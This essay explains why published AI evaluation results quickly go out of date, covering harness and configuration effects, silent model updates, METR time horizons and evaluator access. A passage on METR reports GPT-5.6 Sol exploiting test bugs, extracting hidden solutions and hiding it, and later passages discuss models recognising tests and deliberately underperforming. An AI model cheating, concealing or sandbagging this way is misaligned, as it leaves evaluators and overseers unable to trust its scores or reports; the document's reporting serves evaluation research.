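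If a team chooses an open-weight model so that others can repeat its work, but runs the model through an outside host, another group that downloads the weights may not get the same results. The team can avoid this problem by running the model on its own computers, but the largest models need expensive hardware.

A team that chooses a smaller open-weight model may fall further behind than these averages indicate. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored 140.8, 5 points below an open-weight Qwen model that Alibaba had released the month before. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0. Other researchers could repeat a test of gpt-oss-120b exactly, but they would learn little from it about what the best model could do that week.

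### A study of free news assistants

Testing a weaker product can be deliberate and sensible. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC chose to do this when they studied how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

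The broadcasters tested the free consumer versions "to reflect typical usage", according to Search Engine Journal. That suits the study's aim of finding out what audiences receive when they ask an assistant about current events. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 7% of online news consumers use AI assistants for news, rising to 15% among those under 25.

The participants put the same 30 core questions to all four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and some added questions about local news. They found a significant issue in 45% of the answers. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. About a third of the answers had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major inaccuracies.

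Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with no more than 37% for any of the other three assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so including Gemini raised the headline figure by about ten percentage points.

The main objection to the EBU study is that free products cannot show what AI in general can do. The study did not compare them with the best paid models, which might have made fewer mistakes. By the time the EBU published the results on 21 October 2025, the answers were more than four months old and OpenAI had released GPT-5. The EBU still wrote that "AI routinely misrepresents news content", a claim about AI in general based on four free products. Peter Archer of the BBC was more careful in the EBU's press release (2025), citing "some improvements" but "significant issues with these assistants".

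This objection limits the study's conclusion but does not make the study wrong. The people who received those answers were using the products the journalists tested, and a better model for paying customers would not have helped them.

A stronger model also might not have corrected every mistake. In one example from the toolkit, ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope in May 2025, although the source it cited correctly named Leo XIV. A better model might have read that source properly. In another example, Copilot reported that NATO had 30 members because it relied on a 2023 news story that was accurate when published. Fixing this error may depend more on the product's search system than on the model. Catching both kinds of mistake requires testing the whole product.

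However, many broadcasters removed the blocks that normally stop AI assistants from reading their websites for the study. Ordinary users may therefore have received different answers from the ones the journalists assessed, possibly with worse sources.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A team can learn both what users receive and what AI can do by running the full test on the product people use and a smaller test on the flagship.

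Suppose a team has $2,000 and 1,000 questions about welfare benefits. Each answer costs $0.50 to collect from the free assistant that most claimants use, and $10 from the best flagship, which reasons at length and searches the web. Asking the flagship every question would cost $10,000. The team's whole budget would cover only 200 flagship answers, leaving no money to test the free assistant.

Instead, the team spends $500 on all 1,000 questions with the free assistant and $1,500 on 150 of them with the flagship. It draws the 150 at random before looking at any answers. It compares the models on the same 150 questions, so an unusually easy selection would tend to raise both scores rather than only the flagship's. The team should also try a few questions on the flagship first to check the price, since the number of tokens is hard to predict.

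The free assistant gets 620 of the 1,000 questions right, or 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 65%. On the 150 shared questions, the results are:

| | Flagship right | Flagship wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free assistant right | 87 | 6 |
| Free assistant wrong | 36 | 21 |

The flagship gets 123 of the 150 right, or 82%, and the free assistant gets 93, again 62%. Only the questions on which the two disagree affect the difference between them:

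difference = (36 − 6) ÷ 150 = 20 percentage points

standard error = √(36 + 6 − (36 − 6)² ÷ 150) ÷ 150 = 4 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from about 12 to 28 points.

The full run shows that the free assistant answered roughly six in ten of these questions correctly on the dates of the test. With 1,000 answers, the team can also compare topics, such as housing and disability benefits, if each has enough questions. The smaller run shows that the flagship did substantially better, so the free assistant's failures are not a limit of AI in general. The team cannot conclude that claimants can expect 82% of answers to be correct, because most claimants do not use the flagship. A run of 150 questions is also too small to reliably detect a difference of a few points, or to show how the flagship does on a topic with only ten questions.

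Giving the flagship only the questions that the free assistant got wrong would save money and show how many mistakes the flagship corrects, but it would miss the six questions that only the free assistant got right. The team also couldn't compare the flagship's score with the 62%.

If the flagship had instead got 64% right, the difference would be 2 points, with an interval from about 6 points worse to 10 points better. The team could then say that paying for this flagship brings no large improvement on these questions. It would also have much better reason to doubt that AI can answer them than if it had tested only the free assistant, but it could not rule that out, because it tested only one flagship in one configuration.

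## How results change under a single model name

Even when a team tests a flagship model, the score describes that model in one configuration on one date. The score can mislead even before the developer releases a newer model, because other people may get very different results from the same model with different settings, tools or prompts, or the developer may change the model without changing its name.

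### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on simple turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two top scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two scores come from harnesses that differ in what Astra can retain during a game. On the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. On the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's features also keep Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations (compaction).

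The 62.7% score measures how well Astra plays through the same minimal interface that every company's model gets, so it is the right figure for comparing models. The 99.9% score measures how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, a setup closer to what OpenAI's customers use.

The two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results separate the two influences:

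| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. Spending does not explain the gap, since the maximum-effort run cost about $26,000 on the Standard harness and $17,000 on the Provider Adapter. The comparison cannot show how much each memory feature contributed, because the Provider Adapter uses both.

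Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. On the same harness, Astra's lead is still large at 55 points, but about two-fifths of the apparent 92-point gain came from switching harnesses.

### Gains without a new model

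OpenAI had already tried the same two memory features on Sol in July 2026. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

The original harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind its moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of deleting them.

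OpenAI ran this test itself and has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found that the same features had a large effect on Astra, which makes the result more credible. The result may not carry over to older models, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and a model without that training might gain less.

A better prompt can also raise a fixed model's score. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The model got 59.6% right when asked for a direct answer and 84.0% when told to think step by step.

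Tools can add to what a model achieves, but they also change what the test measures. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and other small programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such tools.

These gains also matter for the capability gap. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, the ECI uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings tried. A better harness can therefore raise an old model's ECI, and a team that used a weak configuration may have seen performance further below the frontier than the capability gap suggests.

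### How losses from configuration multiply

Few studies vary one setting at a time, so it is hard to say how much a typical weak configuration costs. Gringras and Salahshoor offer an illustration based on SWE-bench Verified, the software engineering benchmark. They start from Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, which scored 80.8% averaged over 25 trials, and apply nine downgrades. Each one keeps a fraction of the score, and they multiply the fractions:

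final score = 80.8% × (fraction 1 × fraction 2 × … × fraction 9) = 80.8% × 0.123 ≈ 9.9%

Even small losses compound. Nine steps that each keep 95% of the score would leave 63% of it, and nine that each keep 90% would leave 39%.

The illustration is not a clean experiment, which would keep Opus 4.6 throughout and change only its settings. Four of the nine steps also swap the model:

| Downgrade | Fraction kept | Change of model in the same step | Score after the step |
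|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 | 72.7% |
| Tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% |
| Scaffold (software that organises the model's work) | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.9% |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o | 23.4% |

The other five steps together keep about 42% of the remaining score, bringing it down to 9.9%. By the fourth step, the illustration has moved from a 2026 Anthropic flagship to a 2024 OpenAI model, so much of the fall may reflect progress between generations rather than differences in configuration.

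Only the first three fractions come from scores measured on SWE-bench Verified. The other six, including the one for tools, are estimates that Gringras and Salahshoor bounded using the closest public comparisons. They describe the 9.9%, which nobody measured, as a stylised endpoint.

Multiplying the fractions also assumes that each downgrade costs the same share of the score whatever the other settings are. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how wrong this can be. Starting from 98.6% on the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, cutting the effort to low keeps 99.4% of the score, and moving to the Standard harness keeps 63.6%. If the two losses were independent, making both changes would give:

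98.6% × 0.994 × 0.636 ≈ 62%

The actual score was 17.5%. Low effort reduced the score only a little when the harness preserved Astra's reasoning, but a great deal when it did not. On another task, one setting might make up for the loss of another, and the combined loss would be smaller than the product implies. The 0.123 figure therefore can't be used to correct the results of other studies, but it shows how several modest downgrades could leave a model with little of its best score.

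Gringras and Salahshoor cite more direct evidence from METR, the evaluation group that developed the time horizon measure. METR found in 2024 that prompting and tools affected results more than the model version did on some tasks that required models to act over many steps.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known case of a model changing under its own name is from 2023. Chen and colleagues gave their prime-number test to two snapshots each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, from March and June of that year:

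| Snapshot | Direct answer | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% |

The older snapshot of GPT-4 scored 84% on the test and the newer one scored 51%, so a reader told only that "GPT-4" had taken it could not have known which score to expect. The newer snapshot of GPT-3.5 did much better than the older one.

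An earlier version of the study reported an even larger fall in GPT-4's accuracy, from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. All 500 numbers in that test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a model could score close to 100% on such a set by always answering "prime", and close to zero by always answering "composite" (not prime).

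They tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found roughly this pattern. GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study had not shown any loss of ability. Developers build most of a model's abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training and adjust its behaviour more often and more cheaply through fine-tuning.

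The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. The all-primes objection does not apply to these figures, because always guessing "prime" would score only 50%. But the revised test is easier than the one Narayanan and Kapoor ran. They removed composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and roughly 95% have a factor below 30. The March snapshot could have done well by recognizing composites with small factors and labeling everything else prime.

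The revised results may still reflect a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. The June snapshot called about 99% of the numbers composite. It also didn't follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The accuracy gap between the two snapshots was 33 points when the prompt asked for steps, but only 9 when both answered directly. A different prompt might have led the June snapshot to show its working and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

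Similarly, when asked to write computer code, the June snapshot of GPT-4 more often added text around its programs, so they would not run as written. The test counted them as failures without checking whether the code itself was correct. The change could still have broken a company's product if its software passed GPT-4's output straight to another program. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that users gain little from knowing that an ability still exists if their old prompts no longer bring it out.

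### Silent updates and substituted models

OpenAI gave its 2023 snapshots separate dates, but some model names are aliases, which a developer can point at a newer build without telling users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one such alias, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

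A date in the name does not fully solve the problem. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a service labelled gpt-4o-2024-08-06, whose configuration may change while the provider still regards it as the same model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost savings and infrastructure changes as possible reasons. For instance, a provider may save money by storing a model's parameters at lower precision (quantisation), which can alter its answers.

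Researchers can look for such changes by repeatedly sending the same short prompt and recording the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used this method every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and 7 of the 10 providers. When the researchers asked two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, about the changes, both declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it made changes regularly.

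Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which is another reason not to rely on an outside host for a test that others should be able to repeat. This count depends on how many open-weight and closed models the researchers tracked, so it does not show that open-weight models change more often. A shift in probabilities also does not prove that the model got better or worse at any task.

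Another risk is that companies reselling access to other developers' models may supply a different model from the one they advertise. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a fingerprint made up of obscure facts at the limit of what a model can answer correctly and wrong answers that it gives consistently. Of 28 endpoints checked on six platforms, 7 did not match the advertised model. In a controlled trial, the method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine models. A mismatch in the field does not prove substitution, because an unusual configuration might also change the fingerprint.

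A service can also split requests between models, which is called routing. Sometimes the developer discloses it, as when high-risk questions sent to Claude Fable 5.2 go to an older model. If a reseller does it secretly, a small share of substituted answers may be hard to notice. If 15% of questions go to a model that scores 30 points lower, the overall score falls by only 4.5 points, which a team could easily mistake for ordinary variation. In simulations, Fang and colleagues detected substitution at the 15% rate 95% of the time.

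*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could make detection even harder by recognising benchmark questions and sending only those to the genuine model. The benchmark score would then be accurate for the advertised model but not for the one customers receive.

### Pooling snapshots as "GPT-4"

Changes under one name also cause problems when researchers combine studies. In October 2026, the journal JMIR AI published an exchange about a meta-analysis by Leung and colleagues of language models in mental health care. A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into one estimate. This one pooled four studies under GPT-4 and four under GPT-3.5, and reported that GPT-4 had higher sensitivity, meaning it correctly identified a larger share of the people who had the condition.

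Zhang objected that the studies pooled as "GPT-4" could have used builds from March, June or November 2023, or later versions of GPT-4o. The pooled estimate might therefore not match the performance of any system a clinician could use.

Suppose two studies of one GPT-4 snapshot find a sensitivity of 90%, and two equally large studies of another find 70%. Pooling all four studies would give 80%, which neither snapshot achieved. If the pooled figure for GPT-3.5 were 75%, GPT-4 would appear to be better, although one of its snapshots did worse.

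Meta-analysts normally report I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. Readers could infer from a high value that the four studies disagree, but not whether the snapshots were responsible, because the studies might also have used different prompts, patients or definitions of the condition.

Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors’ Reply*, accept most of this. They describe the pooled figure as an average over closely related models, and say that their comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 was descriptive, not evidence that GPT-4 is superior. They also point out that treatments in a meta-analysis are rarely identical. That is a fair defence of averaging, but a clinic choosing a particular product needs to know how that product performs.

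Zhang's letter appears to be mistaken in claiming that the reviewers did not collect testing dates. Johnson and colleagues reply that an appendix has a date field for every study and lists exact model snapshots for several. Where a study gave no date or version, they left the entry blank rather than guess.

Zhang suggests using publication dates to narrow down which version a study used. A paper from September 2023, for example, cannot have used a snapshot from that November, though it could have used an earlier one. Zhang also asks for a separate analysis of the studies that gave no version. But with only four studies per group, leaving out even one or two would make the estimate much less precise.

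### What retirement puts out of reach

Rerunning the old test on the same snapshot would be the surest way to resolve such doubts, but AI companies do not keep every snapshot available. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months and expected developers using them to keep switching to newer ones.

They could test composite numbers on GPT-4's March and June snapshots only because OpenAI still offered both. If OpenAI had already withdrawn the March snapshot, they could still have pointed out that every number in the original test was prime, but they could not have shown how that snapshot responded to composite numbers.

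Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' responses, so anyone can still score the answers differently, for example by ignoring the extra text around GPT-4's code. Nobody can learn from those records how a retired snapshot would have responded to a better prompt or harness. A team can ask a newer model the original questions, but a different score would not show whether the first result was wrong.

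Newer harnesses make the records less complete. On the Provider Adapter, Astra's reasoning carries over between requests in a form that ARC Prize cannot see. A tester who saved every visible message from those games would still lack some of the information the model used, and could not reconstruct it after OpenAI retired Astra.

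## How independent evaluators test models after release

Once a developer retires a model, the only measurements of it are those people made while they could still run it. For the strongest models, many of these come from four organisations: METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; Epoch AI; and ARC Prize. They don't have to wait for referees as academic teams do, and they can reuse prepared tasks on one model after another. Even so, a result may appear on the day of a model's release, months later or never.

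### How long METR takes

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group measures a time horizon. Staff first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. They try it on a small practice set, choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run each task in a larger set six times, about 1,000 runs in all.

METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to test a model. In theory the runs take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Staff then check whether the model had enough tokens, and several people review any run in which it may have cheated.

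METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. It does not promise to cover every model, and it tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. Delays therefore vary widely. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 fifteen days after release and Gemini 3 Pro eleven weeks after release. It added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on release day because it had tested the model beforehand (METR, 2025).

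On 2 September 2026, METR's page still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, a model from that spring. The newest entry dated from 8 May, before Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out. Anyone who assumed that day that the top model on METR's chart was the most capable available would have been several releases behind. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* has the same gaps because it takes its figures directly from METR's analysis.

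### Access before release

Evaluators can publish results on release day only if the developer gives them early access. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model the best his group has ever tested, so OpenAI must have given ARC Prize access before the launch.

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access through Anthropic's API. One task was a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR calls the evaluation preliminary. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

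The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release. According to TNW, the institute reported in late September on a pre-release version of Astra that it tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that catch dangerous hacking requests) switched off. Someone who bought access to Astra could not have run that test.

Epoch AI runs its own tests and also compiles its index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores.

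The table shows how long some recent results took to appear:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Test period | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | METR | Unknown | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | METR | Unknown | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | METR | Unknown | 15 April 2026 | 55 days |
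| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | ARC Prize | Before release | 3 September 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Before release | 28 September 2026 | 25 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | METR | Ten business days before release | 22 September 2026 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Epoch AI | Unknown | November 2026 | Three weeks at most |
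| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Epoch AI | Unknown | Late 2026 | Unknown |

The delays are far shorter than the typical wait for a journal article. The column of test periods is less reliable, because an outsider can often find out when a result was published but not when the test was run.

### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

Fast publication does little to keep a result current. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, its set of games without instructions, in March 2026. The best scores on comparable terms since then are:

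| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

In March, it was fair to say that the best AI models failed at these games. Four months later the best model scored 30%, and the top score doubled in the next six weeks. That last score was measured with the Standard harness, so the rise did not come from the memory features that raised Astra's score to 99.9%.

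The benchmark could also rank the strongest models well for only a short period. When every model scores below 1%, small differences mean little, and once a model scores 99.9%, a better one cannot score noticeably higher.

General ability does not explain all of the rise. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out in the same month and were half a point apart on the ECI, yet Sol scored only 7.8% on the Standard harness. A team that tested Sol in July would have had almost no capability gap on the ECI but would still have missed most of what the best model could do on these games.

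### Where METR's scale runs out

A prompt test of the newest model can still fail to show how capable it is. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. To find h, METR needs enough tasks of two kinds, those the model usually solves and those it usually fails.

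Claude Mythos Preview solved too many of METR's tasks for METR to measure its time horizon precisely. METR estimated the horizon of an early version at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human that long. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so METR could not tell whether the model's horizon was above or below 16 hours.

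The width of the interval can be turned into months of progress. If horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart showed, the distance from one end to the other is:

4 months × log₂(55 ÷ 8.5) ≈ 11 months

The test therefore could not distinguish a model on the trend from one most of a year ahead or behind. The problem had begun earlier. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points to METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran from 5 to 66 hours, or about 15 months of progress. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

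In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By its February progress report, METR (2026) already considered the new suite nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

#### When a model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

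At a doubling every four months, that range equals about a year and a half of progress, and it comes entirely from the choice of scoring rule. METR did not consider any of the figures a reliable measure of Sol's ability. It did conclude from its wider assessment that Sol was not far above the state of the art, and this conclusion was probably more useful than either number.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. A newer model could therefore score better on a safety test because it has learned to recognise the test. This recognition matters less for questions with a correct answer, unless the model deliberately underperforms.

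#### How far to trust a horizon

Reanalyses of METR's data suggest that the trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual models' horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting humans' failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

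Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, letting the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An old model with a horizon of a few minutes could look further behind a 30-minute model than it was.

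Like METR's tests, *Think Fast* has reached the limit of what it can measure precisely. It tests what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored close to the top, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives only a rough horizon of 8 minutes to an hour.

### Harder tasks and less certain marking

METR published newer results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research and development. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

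The models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks leave more room for a stronger model to improve, but people must mark much of the work and may disagree, so the results are harder to compare over time.

Another solution is a measure without a pass mark. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial of six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, with horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. A better model could find a larger improvement, until nobody can make the training any faster. The estimated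 cost of human work is uncertain because METR based it partly on interviews with two contributors.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that even a precise METR horizon would greatly overstate what models do at work. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of about 4 hours at an 80% success rate. Company data suggest tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment by Naam, and 9 minutes at Google.

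Part of that gap comes from how METR measures human time. Its testers are new to each task, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If so, 4 hours by METR's measure would be 24 minutes of a specialist's time, which is much closer to the company figures. The two sets of figures also cover different models and tasks, so the gap does not show that the benchmark is wrong. But a horizon is not a reliable way to predict how long an AI agent can work unsupervised in an office.

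### Repairing a test

Test questions sometimes contain errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest level, went from 50 problems to 43.

A score on the old set is not directly comparable with one on the new set. If a model got 20 problems right on each, cutting the set from 50 problems to 43 would raise its score from 40% to 47%. To measure progress, someone would have to run the old model on the corrected problems or rescore its old answers on the problems that did not change.

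The corrected Tier 4 was a useful measure of frontier models for about three months. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI checked 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

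About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Claude Opus 4.6, at 80.8%, was already near that limit. The exact limit is uncertain because a faulty test may accept some correct solutions, and a model that has memorized a problem may produce the answer its test accepts. Whatever the limit is, a difference of a few points between top models on this benchmark is weak evidence of which one writes better code. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

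### Models that only their developers can use

Companies also use models they have not released. The clearest public evidence of this comes from METR's study at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the study covered three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training Model 2 in July, so the model had gone unreleased for at least three months when METR published the study on 5 November.

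METR found that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes the difference to its inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not released. METR could include them because Anthropic gave it their benchmark scores, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

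The two numbers are close, and METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers both. But the internal models may change how the trend looks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that they rule out a reading the public models alone would allow, that progress was steady except for a single jump at Claude Mythos.

OpenAI has also disclosed a gap between its public and internal models. In November it released GPT-6.2 and published a graph of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the graph shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Perplexity leaves out everything a model learns in later training, so the gap cannot be converted into ECI points.

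A study of the best public model can have a capability gap of zero and still test something weaker than what the developer's own staff use. This limits any claim the study makes about the best AI in existence, but it is not a flaw if the study is about what is available to the public.

#### What early access adds, and what it costs

Only testers with early or internal access can measure the gap between published test results and current capabilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies also gave METR the models' raw chains of thought, which users normally cannot see. Testers with this access may be able to distinguish a model that failed a task from one that deliberately underperformed.

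In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to speed up their own work. METR could disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but the public cannot check the reasoning and has to take it on trust.

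Early results can also become outdated because developers may keep training a model while others test it. The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints (versions saved during development) of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed 3 of 10 runs, and the later one completed 6 of 10.

Ten runs are too few to show that the later checkpoint was better. If both had the same 45% chance of completing a run, a difference of three or more completed runs would still occur about 26% of the time. The result still shows why evaluators should name the checkpoint they tested and repeat at least some runs on the version that goes on sale.

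### Rules on testing again

Developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, agree to run lighter evaluations of their models at trigger points they choose, such as a set period, an increase in computing power or a change in who can use the model. They also agree to update a model's safety report if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, which could happen after further training, the addition of new tools or a serious incident.

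For their most capable models on the market, signatories must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least about as safe as a suitable reference model.

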